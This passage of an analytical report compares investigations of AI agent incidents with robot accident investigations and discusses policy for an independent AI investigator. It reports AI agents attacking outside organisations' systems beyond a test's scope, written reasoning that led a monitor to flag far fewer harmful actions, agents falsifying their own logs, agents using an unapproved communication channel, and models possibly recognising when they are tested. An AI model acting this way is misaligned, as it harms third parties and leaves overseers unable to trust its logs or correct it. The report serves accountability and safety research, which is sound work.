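| The models | None | Biased reasoning and recklessness, to different degrees in different models |

The models are not a party that can pay damages or carry out a recommendation, so the findings in the last row also apply to Anthropic. No row corresponds to the operator, because no person directed the steps during the runs, which each lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work. If someone had been glancing at the screens, that person might well have been blamed despite having little control over what happened.

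Sato's fault tree for a robot arm fits these events with little change. An agent harms an outside organisation if it can reach that organisation's systems, it acts against them, and nothing stops it. As with the conveyor death of 1978, removing one condition would have prevented the harm. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated, and it found that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour.

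It is more useful to ask who could have removed each condition. Either company could have tested the connection and watched the logs, but only Anthropic could have trained the models differently. Anthropic's prompt served in place of a barrier, but it was only a statement, and it was false. This was as dangerous as putting a "power off" sign on a robot cell without anyone checking the switch.

### Evidence about the models' conduct

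Anthropic's July account relied heavily on the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. In it, the models repeatedly described the real systems as part of a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that they had believed this. In September the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

The written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems. When Anthropic ran it over the record of the most serious incident, which involved the model Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. After a robot accident, a supervisor's explanation can similarly affect how people interpret the physical evidence.

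Researchers have begun to develop methods for such cases. *Model Incrimination*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, points out that harmful behaviour alone doesn't show that a model has harmful aims, because confusion can produce the same action. Its method starts by listing possible explanations for the behaviour. The researchers practised on six artificial situations in which models behaved in worrying ways.

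Anthropic could also rerun parts of the incidents, as an investigator could with a learned robot controller. It restarted the models partway through and changed the evidence they saw. When Anthropic made the real setting clearer to Mythos 5, the model mentioned possible harm more often but mostly acted as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often after Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

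The reruns also overturned one of July's more encouraging findings. An internal research model had stopped by itself when it recognised that its target was real, and this had made Anthropic cautiously optimistic about newer models. In most of the reruns the same model carried on, so the original run was better than its usual conduct. In many robot investigations, investigators have had to draw conclusions from a single event and could not check whether it was typical.

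Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises in which the task was impossible and only accepting failure was rewarded. The company suspected that these exercises made the model lazy. Employees found the version without them more usable, and Anthropic chose that one for release. It now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misconduct.

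An experiment gives this some support. Anthropic took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and trained it further with a larger set of such exercises. It then tested the result in 12 simulated situations, five times each, and had another model score its reasoning for bias from 1 (best) to 10.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Half-trained copy | 5.2 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |
| Same copy, trained with more of the exercises | 2.8 |

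The exercises appear to help, but the experiment measured reasoning in simulations and used a wider set of exercises than the one Anthropic had left out, so it can't show that the rejected version would have behaved well in the real incidents. Anthropic reported that the two versions had behaved similarly in its earlier checks, and it found no single root cause.

The decision nevertheless resembles ones made about robot cells. The company gave up a safety measure of uncertain value because it made the product less convenient. The first program on the line where Wanda Holbrook died also kept more of the line running than its replacement did. In both cases, the people who made the choice never touched the machine on the day of the accident.

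### A second tester and the question of self-investigation

In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with deliberate internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Because the access was deliberate, a configuration error cannot explain these actions. Closing the connection would have prevented harm in both cases, but it would not have changed the model's conduct, which could still cause harm wherever an agent needs the internet to do its job.

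AISI's wider review found such actions in ten of 122 runs across seven models, according to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026). If the 43 runs are among the 122, the other six models took such actions in only one of their 79 runs. That is strong evidence that the models differ, provided they all had comparable tasks.

AISI was also involved in what it investigated, since it had designed the test. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had opened the internet connection and disabled some safety filters, and that its own security team noticed the unusual data transfers. Still, having two investigators was useful, because a reader of only one report might not have learned that they disagreed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the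 most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models did better. One explanation is better training, and the other is that the newer models recognise when somebody is testing them, in which case the improvement might disappear outside the test.

Anthropic investigated its own models in the four incidents. It decided which records to search, ran the experiments and judged how serious the results were. Its first search missed the fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million records found no others of similar or worse severity, but Anthropic designed that search as well.

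Anthropic had little to gain from admitting a training mistake or withdrawing its first diagnosis, so those findings are more credible than the others. It had more to gain from concluding that the conduct was unlikely in ordinary use, that its commercial safeguards would have blocked the main incidents, and that its newest models were better. These conclusions may be right, but they most need an outside check.

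Anthropic signed an agreement for such a check with METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. The agreement had an initial term of eight weeks, provided wide access to records and allowed staff to share confidential information. No METR report on these four incidents is known to have appeared by early December 2026. Irregular said it was conducting its own investigation, which might lead to a different account of the misunderstanding between the two companies.

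### What AI incident records count

Robot injury records have many gaps, but they usually start with an injured person, whereas AI incident records start from several kinds of event. The OECD's monitor separates incidents, in which an AI system led to harm, from hazards, in which one plausibly could have. METR instead counts what agents do. In May 2026, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by making up results.

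California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but defines incidents much more narrowly. As enacted, most of its categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and another covers models that deceive their developers in ways that raise such a risk. The four Claude incidents injured nobody, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so they probably fell outside the law's definition. The reporting duties in the EU's AI Act also focus on serious harm.

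| | Workplace injury records | AI incident records |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Injury to a worker, often above a threshold such as amputation | Harm, possible harm or unwanted conduct, depending on the scheme |
| Main sources | Employers, inspectors, insurers and death certificates | News reports and developers' disclosures |
| Exposure | Number of workers or robots, but not entries into the cell | Usually nothing, occasionally the number of test runs |
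| Near misses | Rarely recorded | Often recoverable, because the agent leaves a log |
| Independence | Mixed, since employers supply many reports but inspectors can visit | Weak, since the developer usually holds the evidence |

The one clear advantage of the AI records is that they include near misses, because an agent that tries a forbidden command and fails leaves a line in a log. People may later count these near misses as harm, as they did with the 18 Japanese near accidents of the 1970s. METR's 44 cases could easily be miscounted in the same way.

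Exposure is as hard to measure as it was for robots. Anthropic's July figures amount to six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI's figure for Mythos 5 is about one in five, which is nearly 5,000 times higher. Anthropic's total also includes Mythos 5, but it covers other models too, and the two counts used somewhat different definitions. The main reason for the gap is probably that Anthropic counted runs in which a model might have reached the internet. It did not publish how many had an open connection, and most may have offered no opportunity for this kind of harm.

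Public databases can also obscure the causes. OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) combines the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in one entry. Its AI-written summary describes agents from both companies as escaping controlled environments and evading containment. OpenAI's agents did break out of an isolated environment, but by Anthropic's account, the Claude models used a connection that people had left open. Someone counting causes from the entry would record two escapes and miss the misconfiguration, much as the summaries of robot deaths left out missing fences.

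Even a careful database can only record incidents that somebody discloses. A coroner will hear of a death caused by a robot, but harm done by an AI agent can go unnoticed. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its July account. Neither had noticed anything, and they might never have known without Anthropic's search.

### The case for an investigator with legal powers

OpenAI allowed two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate its Hugging Face incident. They worked at OpenAI for six days in total and had about 1,300 detailed records to draw on. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that communicated through an unapproved channel. The researchers took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, which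 they valued at about $400,000.

OpenAI set the dates the outside investigators could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. A FACE investigator under similar terms could have described how the robot moved on the day of the accident, but not whether it had hit anyone before or whether the new fence was adequate.

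In roughly 7 per cent of the records the team evaluated, an agent had falsified part of its own log, a problem that robot investigators rarely face. The falsifications were small, but they mean an investigator can no longer assume that the log shows what the machine did. Independent copies, kept where an agent can't access them, would help investigators more than a longer log.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI have called for a federal body modelled on the NTSB. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that they want it to have the power to compel documents and testimony, and the staff to examine the systems involved. They point out that aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records after a crash, while the only outsiders known to have examined the OpenAI incident did so with OpenAI's consent. In September 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office wrote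 to OpenAI to ask whether it had restricted the information available to those outsiders, METR and Redwood.

Companies can voluntarily give outside reviewers better access over time. When METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report from August, Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They expected different terms in future. In October, Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported that METR researchers would get the same access to internal systems as employees. But a company can withdraw access it has granted, and companies have less reason to offer it when they have more to hide.

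One serious argument against a new body is that developers might search their records less thoroughly if each discovery could bring in federal investigators. Wijk and colleagues had a milder version of this worry, and admitted that the fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Investigators with compulsory powers would not have this fear because they would not need an invitation, but those powers alone would not give companies a reason to look for problems.

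Another objection is that the field may not be ready. The NTSB has decades of agreed methods for examining metal and engines, while Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. An official finding of "recklessness" might sound more certain than the evidence allows, as NIOSH's "major factor" did after a single death in 1984. According to METR, investigators would need to run the models, interview staff and search the training data, among other things, and a full investigation could take weeks or months. Few people outside the developers have the skills to do this, and a government agency would have to compete with the developers to hire them.

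Arnold and Llerena try to meet some of the objections by limiting the body's powers. It would open an investigation only when an incident met a clear trigger, and would have to confine itself to that incident. The law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would take priority so that companies did not face several investigations at once. Congress could also borrow the aviation rule that lawyers can't use the NTSB's reports as evidence in a suit for damages. That would separate the investigation of causes from claims for damages, as the FACE programme tries to do.

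Some lawmakers prefer checks before an accident. Reuters (2026) reported in July that six House members from both parties had proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models, with the Commerce Department accrediting the auditors. An auditor might have found the open connection in Anthropic's tests. But audits depend on someone thinking of the right test, and Anthropic's checks before release had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

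The case for requiring records to be preserved is stronger than the case for any particular agency. Keeping records costs little compared with training a model, and investigators cannot recover a model version once it has been deleted. It is harder to decide what should trigger an investigation. If the law required serious known harm, the Claude incidents would probably not have qualified, at least until Anthropic told the organisations affected. If near misses also counted, investigators would have to turn most cases away, judging by one pilot study that recorded 44 cases at four companies.
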